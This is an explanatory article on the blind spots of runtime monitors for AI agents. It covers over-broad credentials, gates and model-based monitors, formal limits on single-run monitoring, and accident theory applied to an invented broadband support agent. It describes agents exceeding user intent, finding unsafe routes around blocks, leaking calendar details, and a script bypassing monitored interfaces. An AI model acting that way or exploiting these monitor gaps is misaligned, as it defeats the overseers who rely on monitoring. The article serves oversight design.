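# AI agent risks that runtime monitors cannot catch, and the controls that address them

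## What runtime monitors see and what they miss

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands on a computer), a browser or a company database. To fix a faulty server, for example, an agent reads the server's logs, changes a setting, checks the result and decides what to do next, often without a person approving each step. Because agents can delete data or send it to the wrong place, companies watch them with runtime monitors. A runtime monitor is software, or a second model, that reads an agent's activity as the agent works and can raise an alarm or block an action.

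Monitors work on the trace, the record of one run of an agent: its inputs, visible reasoning, tool calls and outputs. They need the whole run because a harmful sequence can consist of steps that each look fine. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) mapped 262 papers on validating agents and concluded that testers have to judge complete runs in context, since failures often arise from how planning, memory, tools and users interact. But some failures leave nothing in the trace for a monitor to find, because their causes lie in how somebody designed the permissions, who was responsible for the agent, or how the organization decides whether to stop or continue.

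### How an agent gets its access

An agent gets access to a company's systems through a credential, such as a key, token or account. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes two ways to grant this access. A user can delegate authority so that the agent acts on the user's behalf, or the organization can give the agent its own identity. In both cases, the issuer fixes the agent's authority at the start, and the model that plans the work has no information about how much authority the agent has.

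Agents often have far more access than their tasks require. Parkinson and colleagues take a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and ask it to summarize the open issues of one repository (one project's files and history). The task needs two read-only tools, but a common older type of access token gives the assistant about 40 tools in every repository the user can reach, including 16 that can make changes. This violates the principle of least privilege, under which an agent gets only the access its current task needs.

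*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent is valuable because it can handle whatever comes up, which tempts developers to give it broad tools and credentials at the outset. The excess is easy to overlook because an unused permission causes no errors or complaints and leaves no entry in a log of actions. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud systems in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions.

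### What each kind of monitor reads

The most important difference between monitors is whether they check an action before or after it happens. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) distinguishes events that hold an operation until the monitor returns a verdict from events that only report the operation. A verdict that arrives after the operation has gone ahead can still trigger an escalation or a repair, but it cannot prevent the operation.

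Some monitors check tool calls against rules before the calls run. In the version that *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes, the monitor suspends each call the agent proposes, works out what state the system would be in afterwards, compares that state with a policy, and then allows or blocks the call. Ferrando tested two such rules on scripted runs of an agent that repairs faults and reports on them. One rule required a recent approval and a recent backup point before any repair. The other checked only the destination and text of outgoing reports. The runs contained 34 tool decisions, six of them unsafe. All six unsafe calls went through with no monitor, and two went through with either rule alone. With both rules active, none went through and no safe request was blocked. Each rule lacked information that the other had. Ferrando specified the violations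 in advance, so the experiment does not measure the error rate in ordinary work.

A second model can judge actions for which nobody has written an exact rule. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that monitors the company's coding agent. File reads, and edits inside the project folder, run without a check. Shell commands, web requests and most actions outside the folder go to the second model before they run. It reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they cannot sway the second model, and removes tool outputs because hostile instructions tend to enter through them. Without this context, if the agent proposes to cancel a job that the user never named, the second model cannot tell whether the agent looked the name up or made it up. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* records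 that the company made this arrangement standard on four of the product's subscription plans in August 2026.

Login and network alarms use records from outside the agent that show which account logged in, which machines it contacted, and how much data moved. They compare these records with fixed rules or a baseline of normal behavior. They report what has already happened, unless someone has connected them to an automatic block. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with counterparts in four other countries, recommends such alarms but warns that an intruder using a trusted agent's identity can look normal until a confirmed anomaly turns up.

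All of these monitors sometimes raise false alarms on harmless activity and miss harmful activity. In Anthropic's tests, its second model blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls, and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. A faster, stricter filter on its own missed 6.6% of those actions but blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. The 52 cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the test excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed.

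Accuracy also varies widely with the kind of work. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts from the pattern of an agent's steps whether a run will fail at its task. On one set of coding tasks, 85.9% of its alarms were right and it caught 95.5% of the failing runs. On retail customer-service tasks, the figures were 31% and 60%. The 85.9% overstates how well the monitor picks out failing runs, because about 84% of all the coding runs failed. The runs it flagged failed only 1.02 times as often as runs in general.

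### Active failures and latent conditions

Accident researchers separate the harmful act or mistake that directly sets off an accident, called an active failure, from the weaknesses that let it do damage. *Human error* (Reason, 2000), an article on mistakes in medicine, gives the standard account of this distinction. At Chernobyl, the active failure was the operators' decision to switch off one safety system after another, against the plant's procedures.

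A latent condition is a weakness created earlier by design, management or regulation, which can lie dormant for years, doing no harm until something triggers it. Reason traces such weaknesses to decisions by designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers, which were not necessarily mistaken at the time. People can find and remove a latent condition before any accident, whereas the exact form of the next active failure is hard to foresee. An active failure is an event in a run, but a latent condition may never appear as one, so a runtime monitor may miss it.

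### What it takes to catch a risk

Catching a risk means detecting it in time and responding effectively. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found runtime monitoring to be the most mature way of enforcing safety rules on agents, but with guarantees that extend only a single step or a short way ahead. In one study it discusses, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents that handled customer transactions. Yet in most settings fewer than 5% of the tasks ended both safely and correctly, because the agents found other unsafe routes. The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on the figures, but it shows how a monitor can block unsafe actions without catching the risk.

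Each requirement can fail in its own way. Detection needs evidence, but sometimes the monitor cannot see any evidence of a risk. This is an information gap. If a safe situation and a dangerous one look identical to a monitor, it must give both the same verdict, so one verdict will be wrong. Ferrando proves a general version of this.

In a coverage gap, the evidence existed, but no monitor ran where it was or none checked for it. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that an agent's tools may operate outside the monitored boundary. Ferrando's guarantee that a monitor will prevent unsafe effects also fails if even one call bypasses the monitored interface.

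A response gap occurs when a monitor raises an alarm but nobody takes effective action in time. In the scheme that *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out for testing agents, an alert may simply prompt closer observation, but activity must stop if it could affect real systems or people outside the test, exceeds the agreed limits, or can no longer be monitored properly. Somebody has to agree on those conditions beforehand. Anthropic built one such condition into its product. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person has to decide what happens next. If no person is present, the process ends.

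Only the information gap is a strict limit on monitors. A better rule or a stronger model cannot close it while the monitor sees the same data. Coverage and response gaps are organizational failures. A better detector does not fix them by itself, because even a perfect one must be installed on the system, and someone must read its alarms.

### A support agent with too much access

An invented example shows all three gaps in one company. A broadband provider with 900,000 customers uses an agent to answer support tickets. Each ticket concerns one customer. The agent looks up the account, corrects an address or credits a payment, writes a reply and closes the ticket. An engineer gave the agent a credential that can change every customer's record, because the database offered no narrower one and the launch was close.

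The provider monitors its agent. A rule blocks deletions and large refunds, and a second model reads every tool call alongside the ticket. At 500 tickets a day, the agent produces about 90,000 traces in the first six months. All of them look normal, and the monitors have missed no harmful act, because the agent changed the right record in every run.

A second provider might be identical except that its credential opens only the record of the customer on the current ticket. Its agent would make the same calls, get the same answers and leave the same 90,000 traces. One bad step by the first provider's agent could harm any of its customers, while the same step at the second could harm only the customer on the ticket. A monitor that reads only traces cannot distinguish the two providers, because a trace records what the agent did with its credential but not what else the credential would have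 allowed. The information gap, and the latent condition behind it, have therefore existed since launch.

In the seventh month, the support team adds a script that merges duplicate accounts. It uses the same credential but connects directly to the database, bypassing the interface where the monitors run. The agent starts running the script with too loose a match on names, and each day the script overwrites the contact details of a few customers unrelated to the ticket. The database logs every one of these active failures, but the provider has a coverage gap for three weeks because nobody has connected the log to a monitor or read it.

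Then, on a Friday evening, one run overwrites 3,000 records. A network alarm fires within ten minutes because the account is moving far more data than usual. The analyst on duty sees a known account on its usual server. She cannot find out who owns the agent, and she does not know whether she may shut down customer support for a weekend. Nobody has given her the decision right, the recognized authority to stop, continue or restart the work. She leaves a note for Monday, and over the weekend the provider sends thousands of bills to the wrong people. A more accurate detector would not have helped, because the alarm was already correct and early, and the analyst would still have lacked the authority to act on it.

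The setting is plausible, and the Australian Signals Directorate includes a similar hypothetical in its guidance. An agent that sorts support tickets receives broad access at start-up, and an attacker who compromises one of its components then reaches billing and refunds. In another scenario, about purchasing, the audit logs look legitimate because every action runs under a trusted agent's identity.

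### Could wider monitoring close every gap?

The main objection is that the provider monitored too little. A monitor that read the database's permission settings as well as the traces could tell the two providers apart. If it also read the database log, it would show the bad merges on the first day. If the network alarm triggered an automatic stop, the analyst would have nothing to decide. Official advice tends to support this broader monitoring. The Australian Signals Directorate tells operators to monitor all of an agent's operations, including its internal processes, and to log changes of identity and privilege and audit them regularly. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor built on a tamper-evident store of every action the agent takes. When a safety property fails, the monitor pauses the agent, rolls back the change or escalates.

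The objection is correct that an information gap depends on what the monitor can see, and that a wider view can close it. Ferrando shows this on a small scale. A monitor that received the identity of each incident blocked a report on incident B when only incident A had approval. Without that field, the same monitor allowed the report.

Even with more data, a monitor can flag the support agent's credential as too broad only if it also has a statement of what the agent's work requires. A person has to write that statement and keep it current. Before a monitor can stop the agent automatically, someone has to decide that customer support may go down on a Friday evening. The Australian Signals Directorate describes agent logs as bulky, repetitive and hard to extract signals from, so more logging also means more material to search through.

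The objection also depends on what counts as monitoring. A review of permission settings examines no agent activity, and a company could do it before the agent's first run. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) treats the search for risky combinations of permissions across several agents as a design-time task that complements runtime checks. If such reviews also count as monitoring, the objection is true by definition and doesn't help a company decide where to spend its money.

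Whether wider monitoring is the right answer depends on why real failures happened. It would help if the harm mostly went ahead because no monitor received the evidence, and the organization could have connected a feed that carried it. It would have helped little if people already had the evidence, or even the alarm, and the harm went ahead because nobody had made a decision.

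## What can be proved about monitoring a single run

Computer scientists have worked out which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a single run of a program, and in 2026 several researchers applied these results to AI agents. The limits on what a monitor can enforce come from what it observes and how it can intervene, so a stronger model does not remove them.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

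Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gives the basic result, which covers any mechanism that watches the steps of a running program and halts it when the next step would break a rule. Firewalls work this way, as do agent monitors that check each tool call before it runs.

Schneider proved that such a mechanism can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions. The monitor sees only one run, so the rule must apply to each run separately. The run could end at any moment, so a bad beginning must count as a violation even if later steps could repair it. And a violation must be detectable from a finite beginning of the run, or the monitor could never act on it. A rule that meets these conditions is called a safety property, and it requires that some bad thing never happens.

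One of his examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file, and halt the program if it then tries to send something. A rule that every customer who pays must eventually receive the service is different. However long a customer has waited, the service might still arrive, so no finite beginning of the run proves a violation. A monitor cannot make the seller deliver, although it can stop the seller from doing anything else after taking the payment.

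Monitors also cannot enforce information-flow rules, which limit what an outsider can infer from a system's behavior. Whether a reply reveals a secret depends on what the reply would have been if the secret had been different, and a monitor sees only the run that happened. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as blocking all messages after the program reads anything secret, but this blocks harmless messages too.

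Schneider's guarantee also rests on assumptions that an organization has to make true. Somebody must identify every way of sending a message, because the rule will not cover any that are missed. The monitor must also have enough control over the program to stop the violation. For example, a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource is a safety property, but a monitor cannot enforce it by halting the program, because time keeps passing.

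### Monitors with other ways to intervene

Researchers came to treat Schneider's conditions, plus the requirement that a computer can check the rule, as an exact description of what monitors can enforce. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), showed that these conditions set only an upper limit. A monitor also needs a suitable way to intervene while intervening can still help. For example, a service might lend a resource to one program at a time and be unable to take it back. When one program announces that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another. If the first program then uses the resource again, a monitor can recognize the violation, but too late to prevent two programs from holding the resource.

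Hamlen and colleagues also distinguished monitors that lack the necessary observations from monitors that lack the computing power to use them. More computing power may fix the second problem, but it cannot supply the missing observations.

Some monitors can insert and suppress actions as well as halt a program. Such a monitor can hold back a series of actions while the program carries on as if they had happened, then release them once the series turns out to be valid. This lets it enforce some rules that are not safety properties, such as the rule that a program that does anything must eventually write an audit entry. The monitor holds everything back until the entry appears. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) proves that this works for a class of rules called renewal properties, for which an endless run is valid exactly when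 it has infinitely many valid beginnings.

These monitors still see only individual runs, so they cannot enforce exact information-flow rules. They also cannot hold back an action whose result has to come from outside. For example, a monitor cannot simulate sending an email, wait for the real reply, and then block the email.

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) analyzed gates, which are monitors that allow or block each tool call before it takes irreversible effect. Ray proved that gates can enforce exactly the safety properties whose state they can track, and that monitors able to hold actions back and release them later can enforce more. For example, a rule might require that a confirmation eventually follow every payment. A monitor that can hold actions back could release the payment when the confirmation arrives. A gate cannot recall a payment it has allowed, and if it blocks the payment,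 it may obstruct a run that would have complied.

Gates can still enforce many useful rules, such as a daily cap on transfers to each recipient or a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws access. But enforcement is guaranteed only if the gate's information is correct. If a rule depends on whether an email contains personal information, a fallible model has to classify the email, so the best available guarantee is statistical.

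### Rules about sets of runs

Exact information-flow rules are hyperproperties, a term defined in *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009). A hyperproperty classifies whole sets of runs as acceptable or unacceptable, rather than individual runs as an ordinary property does, so a set can be unacceptable even though every run in it looks fine.

A standard example is noninterference. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the requirement that ordinary users see the same outputs as they would if privileged users had entered nothing. Most real systems, though, have to reveal something about a secret. A password checker, for example, must show whether a guess was right. A realistic rule therefore lists what the system may reveal and requires that nothing else about the secret affects the output.

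*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to an AI agent that manages a calendar. A user asks it to find a time for a team meeting and lets it share when she is free or busy, but not why. In one run, a busy slot holds an ordinary meeting and the agent offers slot 10. In another, the same busy slot holds a confidential interview and the agent offers slot 11. Slots 10 and 11 are free in both runs, so each reply stays within what the user allowed. But if the agent keeps choosing this way, a colleague could compare its offers and work out when she has interviews.

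The rule is that two runs with the same request and the same free and busy slots must lead to the same offer. In symbols, for any runs t and t′:

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

In this rule, low is the request and other open inputs, hi is the private context, and D keeps the part of that context the user agreed to share. obs is the agent's disclosure, and α keeps the parts of the disclosure that matter to the rule.

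Pandey and colleagues proved that a monitor cannot detect any violation of this rule if it reads one run at a time and never raises a false alarm. A run compared with itself has matching inputs and matching disclosures, so every run complies when taken alone. A monitor that never flags a compliant run therefore cannot flag any run. This remains true even if the monitor knows about the interview.

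The theorem uses a strict definition of false alarm. Suppose the agent wrote in its visible reasoning that it chose slot 11 because of the interview. A monitor could reasonably flag that run, but the alarm would count as false because only a pair of runs can break the rule. A single run can therefore contain evidence of a leak without proving one, and that evidence depends on what the agent writes down.

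Most failures are easier to catch. The researchers divided failures of authorization into eight classes and asked which ones a monitor could cover as it received more information. A monitor that sees only the action covers none. Adding facts such as the user's intent, the origin of the data and the consent given so far extends coverage one class at a time. The best-informed single-run monitor covers six classes exactly and a seventh, the copying of secret data into an output, with some false alarms. It cannot cover the calendar kind. The count of seven depends on how the researchers defined the classes, but the theorem does not.

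The paper also rated six existing safeguards from their published designs, without running them. Asking a person to approve each tool call covered none of the classes, because the person sees only the current action. The two strongest designs, which track labels on data as it moves, covered seven.

Tests on nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, separated the effect of information from the effect of ability. Each model judged ten versions of the calendar case three times. When the models saw one step at a time, eight never blocked the leak in their 30 trials. The ninth blocked it in three trials, but also blocked one of 30 harmless controls. All nine blocked an obvious violation, forwarding data to an outsider, every time. When the same models saw both runs side by side, eight flagged the leak in all 30 trials, and the other flagged it in 17.

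Live agents were then tested on a failure that a single-run monitor can catch, in which an agent discloses a calendar bit by bit until the total exceeds what the user agreed to. With no guard, an agent running on Qwen3-30B did this in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the purpose of the task only reduced this to 20 of 60. A guard that kept a running total of the disclosures prevented every case and blocked none of the harmless runs. So even when the trace contains the evidence, catching the failure can depend heavily on what the monitor checks.

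These experiments do not show that agents often leak in the way the theorem describes. A second live agent, running on Gemma-4, never exceeded the agreed total. In a separate audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 80 scheduling runs without letting the private reason affect its offers, which puts its leak rate below about 4% with 95% confidence. An early analysis wrongly reported a leak because the software had counted a word that differed between the two conditions. No single-run monitor could have certified that the agent behaved well in the audit.

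### How much a single run can reveal

Companies usually accept some false alarms, so they need to know how accurate a single-run monitor can be when it is allowed to make mistakes. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives a bound:

balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + TV/2

Balanced accuracy averages the share of violations that the monitor blocks and the share of clean runs that it approves. Guessing gives 1/2. Total variation distance (TV) measures how different clean and violating runs look to the monitor. It is the largest difference, over all sets of traces, between the probability that a clean run's trace is in the set and the probability that a violating run's trace is.

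To prove the bound, let A be the set of traces that a monitor approves, and let P₀ and P₁ be the probability distributions of traces from clean and violating runs. The monitor approves a share P₀(A) of the clean runs and blocks a share 1 − P₁(A) of the violating ones. The average of these two shares is 1/2 + (P₀(A) − P₁(A))/2, and P₀(A) − P₁(A) is at most TV.

Xu's test case is an assistant that serves several customers and tells each one a personal detail, such as a delivery address. In a leak, the detail belongs to someone else. If the leaked address looks exactly like one the customer might have, TV is 0 and no monitor can exceed 50% balanced accuracy. If half the leaks give the wrong kind of detail, such as a blood type instead of an address, TV is 0.5. The best monitor then approves all the clean runs and blocks that half of the leaks, so its balanced accuracy is (100% + 50%)/2, or 75%.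 If every leak gives the wrong kind of detail, TV is 1 and the bound is 100%.

Nine models acting as monitors were at chance at TV = 0, as any monitor must be. At TV = 1 they fell far short of the bound, averaging 60.9% with a best score of 70%, although a 20-line program that checked whether the detail was of the right kind scored 100%. Most of the shortfall came from the instructions. When Xu added one sentence asking whether the stated value was the right kind for the field, the average of seven models rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the gap to 100%. The same sentence changed nothing at TV = 0.

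When TV = 0, only more information can help the monitor. Xu tried adding either a second run of the same request with other customers' data changed, or the customer's true record. Xu tested each with and without an explicit rule to compare the values and block if they differed.

| What the monitor received | No comparison rule | Comparison rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| Two actual runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
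| One run and the true record | 68.2% | 100% |

The figures are average balanced accuracies, and those in the last row come from six models. In the top right cell, the models had to imagine the second run. Their imagined runs matched the real one 1.2% of the time, and the extra reasoning did not make up for the missing data.

The bound is a theorem, but the measured shortfall is specific to these tests. The strongest models tested, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are far behind current ones, so newer monitors may use the available evidence better. Xu does not explain the last 16 points of the shortfall. In an earlier version of the test, the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. Two AI reviewers had missed this clue, and removing it overturned three of the findings.

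Xu also distinguishes between proving a violation and doing better than guessing at whether one occurred. If leaking systems tend to produce different-looking runs from systems that don't leak, TV can be well above 0 and a monitor can beat guessing, even if no single run can prove a violation.

### From identical logs to organizations

The theorems concern programs and agents. Extending them to organizations is an inference, though a short one.

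Two companies could run the same support agent with the same monitors and produce identical logs, even if one allows the analyst on duty to shut the agent down and the other allows nobody to. Because a monitor's verdict depends only on the logs, it must be the same for both companies, just as it was for the two broadband providers whose traces matched although their credentials differed. A longer history does not help if it is also identical.

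Ray proved a similar result for agents. Two systems can produce identical logs when nothing blocks them, and a monitor can perform equally well on both, yet one may stop safely when blocked while the other attempts a new violation. No method can distinguish them using only the unblocked logs. Ray also ran a small agent on 389 tasks with and without a gate. With the stricter of two gates, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was off and five succeeded only when it was on. Some of the five may reflect ordinary variation between runs, but results like these are a reason to test an agent with blocking switched on. Similarly, a company's response to an alarm may not be clear until one occurs.

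The inference is weakest where it assumes that the logs are identical. Real companies differ in many ways, and a company that has stopped its agent before will have a record of it. Logs may therefore contain hints that might help a monitor guess better than chance. The argument is strongest for a company that has never needed to stop its agent, because its authority to do so may have left no record.

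A log could include the name of the agent's owner. This would show that somebody once entered a name, but not that the owner will answer on a Friday evening or has the authority to act. A rehearsed shutdown would provide better evidence, but the company would learn the result from the rehearsal itself, and a monitor could only read the record afterwards.

An automatic stop does not avoid the problem, because Schneider's theorem assumes that the monitor can halt the program, and someone in the company has to ensure that it can.

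### Permissions and runs that have not happened

For a related reason, it is hard to tell from a trace whether an agent has too much access. That depends on all the runs that could happen, including runs that never take place.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), asked in general terms whether a particular user or program, starting from a system's present configuration, can ever acquire a particular right to an object, such as the right to change a file. They called this the safety problem, which is different from Schneider's safety properties. They proved that an algorithm can answer the question in restricted cases, but that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system, even under weak assumptions. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in the paper, including one in a proof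 about a restricted case, which they corrected.

Despite this result, a company can often find out what its agent may do. It can easily look up which customer records a credential gives access to today. The difficulty arises when an agent can use its rights to gain more rights, for example by creating an account or adding itself to a group, and the rules for doing so are complicated. A company can often avoid this difficulty by keeping those rules simple enough to analyze.

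Ray found the same pattern in the rules that gates apply. If a set of rules can use two counters that go both up and down, no program can decide in every case whether the rules would ever block anything. A program can decide this for a more limited rule language that still allows spending caps, quotas and the withdrawal of access, so the restriction need not exclude many useful rules.

### What the theorems leave open

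The impossibility results assume that the monitor reads one run and receives fixed data. The calendar theorem also assumes that the monitor raises no false alarms. A company can relax each of these conditions, though each change has drawbacks.

Accepting false alarms is the simplest option, but it can mean blocking most harmless actions. Ray had 23 models score 132 short instructions, 35 of them harmful, and set each model's threshold to give a statistical guarantee on its miss rate, the share of harmful instructions it let through. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 5%, every model had to block everything, mainly because 35 harmful examples are too few to support a guarantee that tight. With the limit at 10%, one model missed 1% of the harmful instructions and blocked 78% of the harmless ones. When Ray put a gate on a working agent, successful attacks fell from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but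 the gate blocked 78% of the agent's calls and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%.

Comparing runs supplies the missing evidence directly. Pandey and colleagues suggest doing this during operation or in an offline audit, but none of the six safeguards they rated does it. A company must repeat a request with the private data changed, and an agent that detects the test may behave differently. Agents also vary from run to run for harmless reasons. Xu shows that detecting a difference of size ε between two sets of replies takes on the order of 1/ε² repetitions, so detecting a 10% difference takes roughly 100 repetitions and a 1% difference roughly 10,000.

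The company must also decide how much of the reply to compare. In Xu's tests, comparing only the requested detail caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail and 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. Comparing the whole reply caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but flagged 75.7% of clean runs.

Richer logs help when somebody could have recorded the missing fact. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied five general rules to recorded agent runs, including one that forbade deleting anything without earlier approval. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks in one collection, but also 29.3% of harmless runs. The recordings in that collection contained no approvals, so the deletion rule flagged every deletion. More specific rules did better where the recordings included the relevant context, such as the source of a payee's details.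 The paper proposes twelve fields that agent logs should contain, and warns that such rules are only as trustworthy as the records they use.

Inspecting an agent's configuration avoids the limits of monitoring a single run. Schneider's theorem excludes tools that analyze a program before it runs, because they can learn about runs that have not happened. A review of an agent's permissions can do the same.

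A company can also change the system so that the monitor has less to detect. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a secret file whose existence must not affect what a program does. They show that no monitor can enforce this rule in general, but an administrator can alter the program so that its directory listings leave the file out. Similarly, if the calendar agent writes its offers from the free and busy slots alone, the interview cannot influence them. But the agent then can't help the user in ways that depend on knowing about the interview, such as leaving her time to travel back from it.

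## How safety science explains accidents with organizational causes

A company that reviews an agent's permissions before running it is looking for a weakness that has not yet done harm. Safety researchers have studied such weaknesses for decades in power stations, ships and spacecraft, mostly by working backwards from disasters. They largely agree that the last mistake someone made before an accident seldom explains it, but they disagree about what does and how well anyone can measure the danger in advance.

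### Reason's layered defences

James Reason, the British psychologist who popularized the distinction between active failures and latent conditions, studied everyday slips before the disasters of the 1980s turned his attention to organizations. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) argued that operators usually inherit a system's defects and supply only the final trigger for an accident.

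This is also why he thought people could find latent conditions early. Poor training, for example, can leave staff rushed or unaware of a hazard, and either can lead to more kinds of mistakes than anyone could list. But someone who knows the system and has access to it can inspect the training. Better training prevents many mistakes at once, whereas a campaign against one mistake leaves the others.

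One of his examples is the British car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open, took in water and capsized, killing 193 people. The active failure was that nobody closed the doors. Behind this failure, Reason found an overworked and short-handed crew, and managers who pressed them to keep to a tight schedule. The ship also sat low at the bow because of an unusually high tide and an unsuitable dock. The official inquiry found that captains had earlier asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed, and that managers had dismissed the idea. The captain therefore sailed without that information. An inspector could have found the missing light and the short crew months before, but could hardly have predicted who would forget the doors or when.

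Reason also cited an analysis of 180 significant events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984, which identified 387 root causes. He attributed only about 8% of these causes to operators. That matches the share the analysts labelled as failure to follow procedures, so he seems to have counted operators' lack of knowledge or training as the organization's failure. Attributing those causes to operators instead would roughly double their share.

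Reason's 2000 article compares defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a safeguard, such as an alarm, a trained operator or a procedure, and its holes open, close and move. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. Some holes come from active failures and others from latent conditions. Latent conditions can sometimes cause an accident without any mistake by front-line staff. Hopkins (2023) points out in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* that the crews of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia did nothing to cause the accidents that killed them. Managers had made the decisive choices before launch.

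### Why a shared cause defeats layers

Layered safeguards work well if they fail for different reasons. If two safeguards each miss 1% of dangerous actions and their failures are independent, only 0.01% of those actions (1% × 1%) will get past both.

Engineers use the beta-factor model to allow for shared causes. It splits each safeguard's failures into a share β that hits both safeguards at once and a remainder that strikes each one independently. If each safeguard fails with probability p, then

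P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this gives 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081, or about 0.11%. Out of 100,000 dangerous actions, about 108 would get past both safeguards, compared with 10 if the failures were independent. The shared cause accounts for 100 of the 108.

A third safeguard with the same weakness would stop only about eight of the 108 and leave the other 100. Keeping two safeguards but cutting β from a tenth to a hundredth would leave about 20. The tenth is only an illustration, and a company would have to estimate its own β from how often its safeguards have failed together. At the broadband provider described earlier, the rule and the second model both ran at an interface that the account-merging script bypassed, so for that script they failed together every time.

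The organization itself can also be the shared cause. Reason (1998) argued in *Achieving a safe culture* that culture is uniquely suited to lining up the gaps in a system's defences because it affects all of them. A company's hurry to launch may lead it to issue a broad credential, shorten testing and understaff the team that responds to alarms.

### Drift, deviance and complexity

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, explained how an organization can become unsafe without anyone deciding it should. Managers press for lower costs, and workers look for easier ways to do the job. Both pressures move everyday practice towards the limit of safe operation. People often cannot see that limit, and each small step towards it brings a benefit and no accident, so practice keeps moving. Larouzee and Le Coze contrast this with Reason's view. Rasmussen saw people as constantly adapting, usually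 successfully, and an accident as the product of many such adaptations interacting. If he is right, a single review of an agent's permissions soon goes out of date, because people will keep adjusting them.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how people inside an organization experience drift. Before Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers had found damage to the rubber seals of the shuttle's booster rockets on several flights. The shuttles had returned safely each time, and NASA came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching in the cold, but pressures at NASA and its contractor kept the warnings from stopping the launch. A company might drift in the same way if it restarted an AI evaluation after a run that broke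 the rules but caused no visible harm.

Rasmussen's explanation centres on pressure, and Vaughan's on how a group's idea of normal changes, so the remedies differ. Relaxing a deadline may slow the drift Rasmussen described, but people who have come to see a warning sign as normal may keep ignoring it even when they have plenty of time.

Charles Perrow, another sociologist, was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and are so tightly linked that a failure spreads before anyone can step in. A new safeguard adds another part that interacts with the rest. In 2024, for example, a faulty update to a widely used security tool crashed computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets.

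Reason accepted part of this. He warned in a 1990 paper that layers of defence make a system opaque to the people who run it. But he also expected that fewer latent conditions would be enough to cause an accident in a simple system with few defences. Neither position settles whether one more monitor on an AI agent would help, because that depends on how many failures it would catch that the existing safeguards miss and what new ways of failing it would introduce.

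Research on high-reliability organizations gives some reason for optimism. A group led by Todd La Porte at Berkeley studied US air traffic control, a power company and two Navy aircraft carriers, all of which did hazardous work under time pressure with very few serious failures. When the workload rose, authority passed from the highest-ranking people to the most skilled, and in an emergency everyone took up rehearsed duties. But the group chose organizations with good records, so its findings cannot show how often other organizations with similar arrangements have had accidents.

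### Leveson's model of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, proposed a model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It explains an accident as a failure to keep a system within its safety limits. All the parts can work as designed and still interact dangerously, so an investigator who looks only for broken parts may not find the cause.

Her method for finding hazards in advance is STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis). Analysts list the losses the organization cannot accept and the states of the system that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who controls what, with commands running down and feedback running up. For each command, they work out when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, or end it too soon. Finally, they look for ways each of these dangerous cases could happen.

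At the broadband provider, one command is to stop the agent, and failing to give it is dangerous while the agent is overwriting records. The command might not be given because the alarm never reaches the analyst on duty, or because she receives it but has no authority to act. Someone using STPA could have identified both possible causes before launch, even though the alarm itself worked correctly.

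### Objections to Reason's model

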